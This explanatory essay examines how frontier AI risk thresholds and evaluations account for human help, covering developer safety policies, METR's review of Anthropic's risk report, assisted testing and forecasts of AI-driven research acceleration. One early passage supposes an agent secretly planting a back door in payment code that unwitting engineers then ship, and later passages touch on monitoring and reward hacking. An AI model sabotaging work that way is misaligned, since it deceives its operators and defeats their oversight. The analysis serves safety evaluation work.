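How much help a model gets from someone misusing it depends on who that person is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. They can tell the model that a step failed and ask again, but they can seldom correct its science. The second concerns well-resourced teams that lack only a world-class specialist, for example a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team could correct many of the model's mistakes, so testing the model alone or with novices would understate the danger.

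OpenAI describes its highest cybersecurity threshold in terms of what a model can do unaided. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its Astra model reached this level because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that can't do this might still be dangerous in the hands of a skilled hacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this objection to the company's lower cyber threshold, which also refers to automating attacks, because AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it can automate their attacks. Testing for autonomy is still useful because skilled hackers are scarce, and an agent that doesn't need one can attack thousands of targets at once.

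When an AI acts against its operators, nobody willingly helps it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says this threat "revolves around AI autonomously causing harm". An unassisted evaluation is therefore mostly the right measure, though operators can help without knowing it. Suppose the invoice agent hides a back door in the payment code. The engineer who corrects the customer key then helps ship the back door along with the rest of the job. A realistic test would let people help with the official task but not the hidden one.

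People's involvement also makes this kind of harm less likely. Anthropic would consider it very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex technical work and people always reviewed and reworked the output. It would consider the harm highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, depending on their goals and on how well the company monitored them. An engineer who often steps in has more chances to find the back door. As agents need fewer corrections, developers lose some of these chances unless they review the work for other reasons.

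In AI research, the people working with the model are experts and want it to succeed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review Claude's coding instead of typing the code themselves. Fortune reported that OpenAI defined its goal of an "automated research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI says in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that it wants people to remain part of the loop in which AI improves AI. A test of a model working alone can show whether it could replace these researchers, but not how much faster they work with it.

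The word "automation" can hide this difference. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates AI research. A model that needs a hint on every task can contribute to automation in that sense, but not if automation means replacing the researchers.

### Which research thresholds require full automation

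Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and all three count acceleration as well as replacement.

| Developer and threshold | What would cross it | Must AI replace the researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to about five times the cost | Yes |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI capabilities advance at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research | No |
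| OpenAI, High | Researchers benefit as much as if each had a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or several months in which a generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024 | OpenAI calls this level fully automated research, but speed alone can show it |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | No |
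| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Yes |

Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. The first condition is that models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". The alternative is that the rate of progress doubles, compared both with what the company would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. The company must also think the trend will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

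OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose thresholds date from April 2025, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before deploying it. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind's levels come from the third version of its framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan announced in September 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

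The thresholds differ a lot in how much acceleration they allow. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, for a gain of $9^2 = 81$ times. On the same scale, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would be a gain of $9^5$, or about 59,000 times.

In its August 2026 report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says its greatest concern is a gain of between $10^3$ and $10^{10}$ within a year. At the example's normal rate, that is about 3 to 10.5 years of progress in one year. Anthropic treats the doubling as a possible early warning of such a gain. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up falls within that range, so a developer that waited for it might act only after the dangerous period had begun. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement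 is fundamentally flawed* also objects that the framework doesn't define a superhuman research scientist. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

Anthropic has twice clarified what it means by doubling. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, so an engineer who gets twice as much done with an agent doesn't cross it. In July, the company added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, in which case the overall trend might continue.

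Anthropic's acceleration threshold therefore corresponds closely to the rate link. It counts human help without anyone having to separate the person's contribution from the model's, but only if the overall pace changes, and such a change takes time to show. It can also be hard to tell whether a company has crossed the threshold. METR's November estimate for Anthropic ranged from well below a doubling to well above it.

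### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

A threshold based on how much AI accelerates research is of little use if the evidence covers only whether AI can replace researchers. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found this weakness in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. The verdicts below come from that review.

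| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields, with AI research as the early proxy | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
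| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If confidence in the first claim falls, Anthropic's risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

METR did not agree with only one step, the inference from "no full automation" to "low risk". In its example, AI systems do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. This arrangement could still accelerate AI progress massively.

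Suppose a research team spends one day a week deciding what to try and four days trying it. If AI did the four days' work almost instantly, the team could finish five times as many projects. Progress would increase less than fivefold, because experiments need computing power and progress doesn't rise in proportion to the number of projects. But the same model might score zero in an unassisted evaluation because it chooses a poor question every time, and the developer couldn't tell from that score that the model would speed up the team's research.

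Anthropic monitored the pace of improvement for signs of acceleration and shared some of the results with METR. However, its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its agent harness and tools. An entry-level researcher gets direction from colleagues, so the question allowed for some human help. It didn't cover a model that can't replace anyone but makes the whole team faster.

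METR criticised the survey on several grounds:

- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.
- Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, which could push people towards answers that imply less risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
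- The survey's title and introduction told employees that it would help rule a risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Sixteen answers are few, and METR's own trial with programmers had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work.

One of the five participating employees never directly said after the follow-up whether they believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed it did, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

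METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The outside evidence also concerns automation more than acceleration. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

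METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey and add the word "modest" to its account of the question, so it prepared an updated review without those two objections. Both versions included the objection about acceleration and a recommendation to track earlier signs, such as research spending and the efficiency of algorithms.

Anthropic's August report covers both replacement and acceleration in more detail. It introduced CoBench to assess replacement, using problems that arose and were solved inside the company. A model's score is the share of these problems whose root cause it can find, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solves reliably. An internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. The company also judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but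 not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR had found this kind of estimate missing from the main argument in February, though this one is the company's judgement of its own work.

### Tests that count help

An assisted evaluation scores a model together with a person who helps or uses it. The main difficulty is controlling how much the person contributes, since someone who knows the answer can make any model pass by giving it the answer.

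One solution is to write the help in advance. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, does this by breaking each task into intermediate questions that lead towards the solution. In the invoice job, such questions might be "Which fields could identify a customer?" and "In which of them do two customers share a value?" Every model gets the same questions, so the results are comparable. A model that succeeds only with the questions can carry out the steps but can't work out what they are. But the questions follow one route to the solution, so they don't help a model that takes another.

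Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used a more flexible method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The model proposes several actions and an expert picks the best, so the expert can't contribute an idea that the model never proposes. Each choice among $N$ options conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, which gives a measure of how much help the model needed.

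In the invoice job, the agent picks the account number 1% of the time. If it makes 100 proposals at that step, at least one is right 63% of the time, and the expert's choice conveys up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. Someone choosing at random would pick the same proposal once in 100 tries. More generally, if a model succeeds with probability $p_h$ when an expert supplies $b$ bits through such choices, its unaided pass rate satisfies

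$$p \ge p_h\, 2^{-b}$$

This has the same form as the bound on hint reliance in the theory of training with hints. A model that needs 3 bits of help succeeds alone at least an eighth as often as it does with help, so ordinary reinforcement learning could probably find those successes. At 30 bits, the guaranteed minimum falls to about a billionth as often. The measure could therefore distinguish tasks that a developer can soon train the model to do alone from tasks that only look close.

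Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to a person's performance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people with only ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and the two together. If the three scores are $H$, $A$ and $C$, uplift is $C/H$. For the claim about human help, $C/A$ is more useful because it measures how much the person adds to the model, and it can differ greatly from $C/H$.

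| | Skilled user | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 1% |
| Model alone | 30% | 30% |
| Together | 45% | 31% |
| Uplift, $C/H$ | 2.25 | 31 |
| Gain from the person, $C/A$ | 1.5 | 1.03 |

The novice gets an enormous uplift from the model but adds almost nothing to what it can do alone. An unassisted evaluation would have predicted well how the novice and the model would do together, but it would have missed a third of the successes the model had with the skilled user. A large uplift in a misuse study is therefore no evidence that human help extends what the model can do.

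Vaccaro and colleagues want these studies to be large enough to detect the smallest dangerous uplift, for instance a factor of five, with 95% probability, because they consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm. When a person scores zero alone but succeeds with the model, uplift is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that the model gives people a new capability. Participants can't build weapons, so researchers also have to show that success on a harmless substitute predicts success on the real task.

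*AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes extending joint testing to AI benchmarks in general. In "centaur evaluations", named after chess teams of people and computers, a person and an AI solve the task together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson worry that testing AI alone encourages developers to build systems that replace people instead of working with them. Their concern is mainly economic, but the same tests would suit AI research, where the danger comes from people and models working well together. A developer would need to run them with its own experts, since volunteers without research experience couldn't give the guidance that matters.

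### The case for testing models alone

Unassisted evaluations are hard to replace because running one again takes little more than computing time and every model faces the same conditions. In an assisted evaluation, the result also depends on who helped, how well they knew the model and how tired they were. A new model may score higher only because the participants have had more practice. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves describe static tests as fast and reproducible, and note that studies with people can take months while new models arrive far more often. Such a study may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

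They suggest running human studies only occasionally and using the results to estimate uplift from a new model's benchmark scores. This would keep most of the convenience of unassisted tests, and it works as long as the relationship between uplift and benchmark scores stays the same. If newer models gain more from help than older ones did, which the rate link requires, the estimates would be too low when they mattered most.

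A developer can also leave a safety margin. If help is known to double the length of the tasks an agent can finish, the developer can introduce precautions when the agent alone reaches half the dangerous length. Under its early policy, Anthropic aimed to leave a similar margin, a sixfold buffer of effective compute between the models it had tested and the dangerous level. The company dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations couldn't yet support confident predictions of how large it should be. Likewise, a margin can cover human help only if somebody has measured how much the help adds, which requires assisted evaluations.

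A margin for human help suits threat models of misuse and AI research, where the helper could contribute a lot. If an AI is working against its operators, a large margin for willing help would mostly account for help that nobody gives.

### What a model can do now and what the next will do alone

If an evaluation leaves people out, the developer may misjudge what the current model can do with help (the reach link) or how soon a later model will do the same work alone (the learning and rate links).

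Suppose an agent alone can do tasks that take a person 8 hours, and a developer considers 64-hour tasks dangerous. The length of task the agent can do alone doubles every four months, and human help always doubles the length it can finish. The table shows how long the developer has before the agent can do 64-hour tasks, both at that pace and if training on guided successes shortens the doubling time to three months.

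| | Until the model does 64-hour tasks with help | Until it does them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Doubling every three months | 6 months | 9 months |

A developer who extends the old trend in unassisted tests expects the danger in 12 months. If the danger comes from the agent working alone, that forecast is right at the old pace and three months late at the new one. If it comes from people and agents working together, the forecast is four months late even at the old pace. The two errors can also combine, making the forecast six months late in this example. But the new pace, a three-month doubling time, is an assumption, and it would require corrections to add more to growth than they already do.

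For misuse, misjudging the current model is the more urgent error, because an attacker can help it today. That error is small for an AI acting against its operators, but the developer could still misjudge the next model if corrections on ordinary work make it much more capable of acting alone. Both errors matter in AI research, where they can reinforce each other because researchers use today's model to help build the next one.

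An assisted evaluation could help predict the next model's abilities as well as assess the current model's. An evaluator would give a small, fixed amount of help on every task that a model fails, record the tasks it then completes as near misses, and test the next model on all of the failed tasks without help. If the next model solves far more of the near misses than of the other failures, assisted scores give an early warning that unassisted scores don't. This wouldn't prove that training on help caused the improvement, because near misses are easier and any better model should solve them first.

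## Models and forecasts of the rate of improvement

Forecasts that extend METR's time-horizon trend already include the effect of past human guidance, since people wrote demonstrations, chose tasks and built checkers for the models the trend is based on. Guidance would therefore make AI improve faster than these forecasts predict only if it became more plentiful, more effective or better used than it was in the past.

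Suppose guidance accounts for a share $s$ of the growth in time horizons. If its contribution rises by a factor $m$ and nothing else changes, growth speeds up by a factor of

$$1 - s + sm$$

The table applies this to METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Share of growth due to guidance | New doubling time if its contribution doubles | If its contribution rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 months | 3.0 months |
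| 10% | 3.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 30% | 2.8 months | 1.6 months |

Nobody has measured $s$. If it is 5%, twice the contribution would change the doubling time by less than METR's measurements could reliably detect.

Even a growing number of corrections may not speed up progress. If each doubling of that number adds the same amount of progress, and the number has doubled every year, it must keep doubling every year just to sustain the trend. Progress would speed up only if the number grew faster than that. A training method that gets twice as much out of each correction would have the same effect as one extra doubling. The next model would improve more than usual, and progress would then return to its old rate.

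Developers could look for such changes by checking their own records to see whether the number of corrected attempts used to train each generation of models is growing faster than before. They could also train two copies of each new model, one with corrections and one without, and check whether the difference in their performance on unaided tasks widens from one generation to the next. To tell whether improvement comes from better use of corrections or from better data, they could train on the same old corrections with an old and a new method. No developer has published any of these comparisons.

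### Earlier hopes for a jump

The time-horizon trend got steeper as developers expanded reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. If large increases in reinforcement learning had worked as well as those arguments suggested, models might have reached an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

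Developers have been improving their training tasks for years, and those improvements are part of what produced the trend. This counts against expecting a leap from each new supply of training material, whether better environments or people's corrections. Someone who predicts growth above the trend has to explain why the next improvement will be larger than the earlier ones.

Greenblatt's forecast was too cautious for at least one developer. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below what METR later estimated for Anthropic. But METR's estimate doesn't show that better environments or corrections caused a jump. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, and much of its evidence came from easily checked work, where Greenblatt had thought rapid progress most plausible.

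### How the AI Futures model counts partial automation

A forecaster can also model the causes of progress instead of extending a trend line. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI development, and then rebuilt the model as the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model starts from METR's time horizons and estimates when there could be an Automated Coder, an AI able to replace a developer's entire coding staff. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's contribution to research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

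In this model, AI speeds up research well before it replaces anyone. Faster coding lets a team set up experiments sooner, but the experiments still need computing power, and each further gain in efficiency takes more research than the last. The team also needs what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose good directions and learn from experiments. Doubling the speed of coding therefore makes overall progress much less than twice as fast.

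The December 2025 version moved the expected arrival of a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone, from January 2027 to December 2031. These dates use one forecaster's median settings, and both versions assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The delay of about five years had four sources.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
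| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments limited by computing power | 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The first row bears directly on the claim about human help. The *AI 2027* model had assumed that if AI doubled the productivity of software research and kept it doubled, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though discoveries get harder. It also overestimated how much early AI would speed up research. Halfway to the milestone, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the model assumed half the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so if the final speed-up were tenfold, AI would already make research about 3.2 times as productive. Part of this overestimate came from a bug. Correcting these assumptions greatly reduced the estimated effect of partial automation, the stage at which people and agents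 work together.

The model includes people's help in this joint productivity, which covers the reach link. It treats the learning link more crudely, by assuming that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guessed that modelling data properly would delay the milestones a little, at least where developers can't rely on synthetic data. Plentiful records of guided successes would tend to bring the milestones forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, suggested something similar: learning from a whole fleet of deployed agents might offset models' need for large amounts of data. So the forecasters had considered the idea behind the learning link, but they had no measurements to model it with.

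### What the 2026 updates changed

In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year at an 80% success rate. Most of the evidence for faster progress thus came from unassisted evaluations, even though these tests supposedly miss such progress.

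Kokotajlo had wanted a different measure all along: the uplift that programmers get from AI. In August 2026 the forecasters added it to the model. Their simplest version assumes that uplift beyond 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $u_0$ today and the excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a target $u^*$ after

$$d \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

months. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives about 21 months.

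Uplift measures people and AI together, so it includes the help that time horizons leave out. If unassisted tests were badly misleading forecasters, using uplift should have changed the forecast dates a lot. It changed them only slightly, and Kokotajlo's forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue were close together. This is some evidence against the rate link, but it is weak because the same person chose the settings for all three methods. The uplift figures also relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work.

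The November update was a much bigger revision, and came just after the publication of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the doubled pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated increase in pace falls from a factor of about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

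Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the use of AI was by itself making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world.

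| What the forecasters extended | Expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

These forecasters underestimated the rate of progress, as the rate link predicts. But the measure that counts people and AI together gives the latest date in the table, so leaving out human help doesn't explain the error. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model failed.

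### How much of the acceleration could come from steering

A doubling of overall progress requires a far larger change in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Suppose better algorithms normally supply a share $a$ of the growth in effective compute, and training compute supplies the rest. If algorithms start to improve $x$ times as fast, the overall pace changes by a factor of

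$$(1-a) + ax$$

With $a = \tfrac12$, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Discovering better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on trend, $x$ is the square root of the increase in labour. Tripling the pace of discovery therefore takes nine times as much effective labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the uplift needed may be about tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold.

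The same calculation puts a rough limit on how much people's steering can contribute through reach. If steering doubles the useful research that a company's agents complete, and this counts as a doubling of labour, algorithms improve $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as fast and the overall pace rises by about 21%. That would be a valuable gain for a company, but it would raise growth above the trend only if the steering was new.

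In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of this compute. In one model that Tadepalli uses, twice the usual amount of experiment compute would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

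Tadepalli also finds the reported uplifts implausible. A sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant, so the comparison leaves out its contribution.

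Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But under either explanation, progress could accelerate without any model learning more from people's corrections. The acceleration is therefore strong evidence that the old trend was too slow, but very weak evidence about whether learning from corrections speeds up progress.

### Two meanings of threefold acceleration

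Proposed warning thresholds for acceleration differ in what they measure. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) proposes a danger threshold of software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. At that rate, a developer that used to halve the computing power needed for a given result every year would halve it every four months, an eightfold saving per year. In its 2025 forecasting pilot, METR instead asked about a threefold acceleration in effective compute, which includes growth in training compute as well as software progress.

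Under Cotra's formula with $a = \tfrac12$, these events are very different. If training compute kept growing as before, Davidson's threshold would double the growth of effective compute, while a threefold acceleration of effective compute would need software to improve five times as fast. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI corresponds to software improving about 2.4 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the historical baselines differ, but it puts Anthropic between Davidson's warning sign, a doubling of software progress, and the danger threshold.

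Davidson thinks a developer should pause at the warning sign unless it has strong protections in place. The sign is usually three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, if AI is a plausible cause. One year's worth in six months would be enough if AI is very likely the cause. This test includes the effect of people's help because it measures the pace that people and models reach together.

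Its weakness is that a sudden acceleration might leave no time to react. Davidson therefore adds a test of what a model can do autonomously, such as whether it can complete five of ten research tasks. The test works only if a model that fails it couldn't plausibly speed up software progress threefold. That condition might not hold for a model that completes two of the ten tasks alone but eight with a hint, because the developer's researchers would be there to give the hints. METR criticised Anthropic's February argument for a similar gap. Davidson's condition may still hold, because a threefold speed-up would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of research tasks. A developer would need an assisted evaluation to check it.

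The participants in METR's pilot also said how various test results would change their forecasts.

| Assumed result | Experts' median chance of threefold acceleration by 2029 | Superforecasters' median chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected to learn little from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would have thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would have remained far more sceptical. The published conditions concern AI matching or replacing people, so it would be useful to ask both groups how their forecasts would change if models still failed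 month-long projects alone but completed them with a few hours of guidance.

### What a rescued task costs

Human help can speed up growth through learning only if it is a better use of money, computing power or people's time than the alternatives. In Upwork's trial, a round of feedback took about 20 minutes, which would cost about $33 with an expert who earns $100 an hour. Developers usually pay $200 to $2,000 for a training task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, that developers then spend even more, about $2,400 per task, on computing power during reinforcement learning.

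The comparison understates the expert's cost, because each rescued job in that trial took about five rounds, and five rounds would cost $167. Reinforcement learning also needs an automatic checker, which comes with a purchased task but not with the expert's comments.

If help costs $h$ per rescued task, training costs $c$, and a share $t$ of the rescued tasks transfer, so that the next model can do them alone, then each newly learned task costs

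$$\frac{h + c}{t}$$

| Share of rescued tasks that transfer | Help alone, $33 | Help and training | Five rounds of help and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $33 | $2,430 | $2,570 |
| 50% | $67 | $4,870 | $5,130 |
| 10% | $333 | $24,300 | $25,700 |

The low price of a correction matters little by itself. Five times as much help adds only about 5% to the total cost, while a fall in transfer from 100% to 10% multiplies it by ten. Purchased tasks cost $2,600 to $4,400 each, including training. Even with a free checker and help that works the first time, rescued tasks would have to transfer 55% to 94% as often as purchased ones to be equally good value.

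However, $33 of help only has to save 1.4% of the $2,400 spent on computing power for a task to pay for itself. When every rollout fails, the model learns nothing from GRPO, so a correction that leads to one success could make the task useful. Supervised fine-tuning on a corrected attempt should also need much less computing power than repeated rollouts, which would make the expert's time a larger part of the cost.

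The budget also determines which input runs out first. With $E$ hours of expert time, $e$ hours per rescued task and a computing budget $B$, the number of newly learned tasks is

$$N = t \times \min\left(\frac{E}{e}, \frac{B}{c}\right)$$

Suppose a developer has 50 experts who each work 1,600 hours a year, and $240 million of computing power, enough to train on 100,000 tasks.

| Expert time per rescued task | Tasks the experts can rescue | Limit on training | Learned at 10% transfer | Learned at 50% transfer |
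|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 240,000 | 100,000, set by computing power | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 minutes | 48,000 | 48,000, set by experts | 4,800 | 24,000 |
| 8 hours | 10,000 | 10,000, set by experts | 1,000 | 5,000 |

On short tasks, more experts would add nothing once the computing power runs out. On long tasks, expert time becomes the limit, although the experts' wages are only $8 million. A rich developer could hire more experts, as long as enough people know the subject. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is. Another interviewee worried about how to ensure that contractors aren't just using language models.

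Better transfer helps in every row, whichever input is scarce. It is also the quantity that developers of large agents have published least about.

### Tasks without a reliable checker

Adding experts or computing power doesn't help much if the training program can't detect success. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good task, and a reliable checker usually takes many revisions. Tests also leave much of a solution's quality unmeasured. One researcher pointed out that many programs may pass even though some reflect better engineering choices than others.

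Human judgement should therefore help most where automatic checks are weakest. But judging every attempt by hand is slow, so progress in those areas may lag well behind progress in mathematics and code.

Lorica notes that much of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. Tadepalli finds it plausible that vaguely defined tasks will hold AI back even after it can automate AI research. If so, a forecast based on easily checked tasks could overestimate how fast AI will improve in the rest of the economy, whereas the claim about human help implies that forecasts based on autonomous tests underestimate improvement.

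### If models do the guiding

Experiments with machine-written hints and automatic robot helpers suggest that people won't have to supply all the guidance. Suppose a company's experts make 100,000 corrections a year, and models learn to make nine of every ten corrections the next agent needs. With the same experts, the total can then rise to a million a year. This tenfold increase could push progress above its earlier trend while it lasts. After that, guidance grows only as fast as the company can run and improve the models that give it.

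Human help would then speed up improvement only temporarily, and would matter most while agents still need knowledge that people have and other models can't yet supply. That period may already be well advanced for short programming tasks, but OpenAI's records show that people were still steering many half-day research tasks in summer 2026. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will outdo the best human researchers in 2027, people's corrections have little time left to speed up AI research. Those corrections could matter for much longer if Tadepalli is right, especially on work that is hard to check.

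Unassisted tests could still lag behind what developers can do with AI, even when no person helps it. Testing one agent alone would miss what it achieves when a second model reviews its work, although evaluators could fix this by testing the two together. Tests of released models also miss the newer models that companies use internally. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in progress, whereas its internal models show continued acceleration.

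Long tasks are also expensive to use in tests, because METR has to pay people to do each one before it can calculate a time horizon. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that this would become too expensive by 2027. If preparing longer tests starts to take more time than training the next model, the delay in testing will grow and the measured growth rate will be too low. A constant delay would make forecasts late without distorting the rate.
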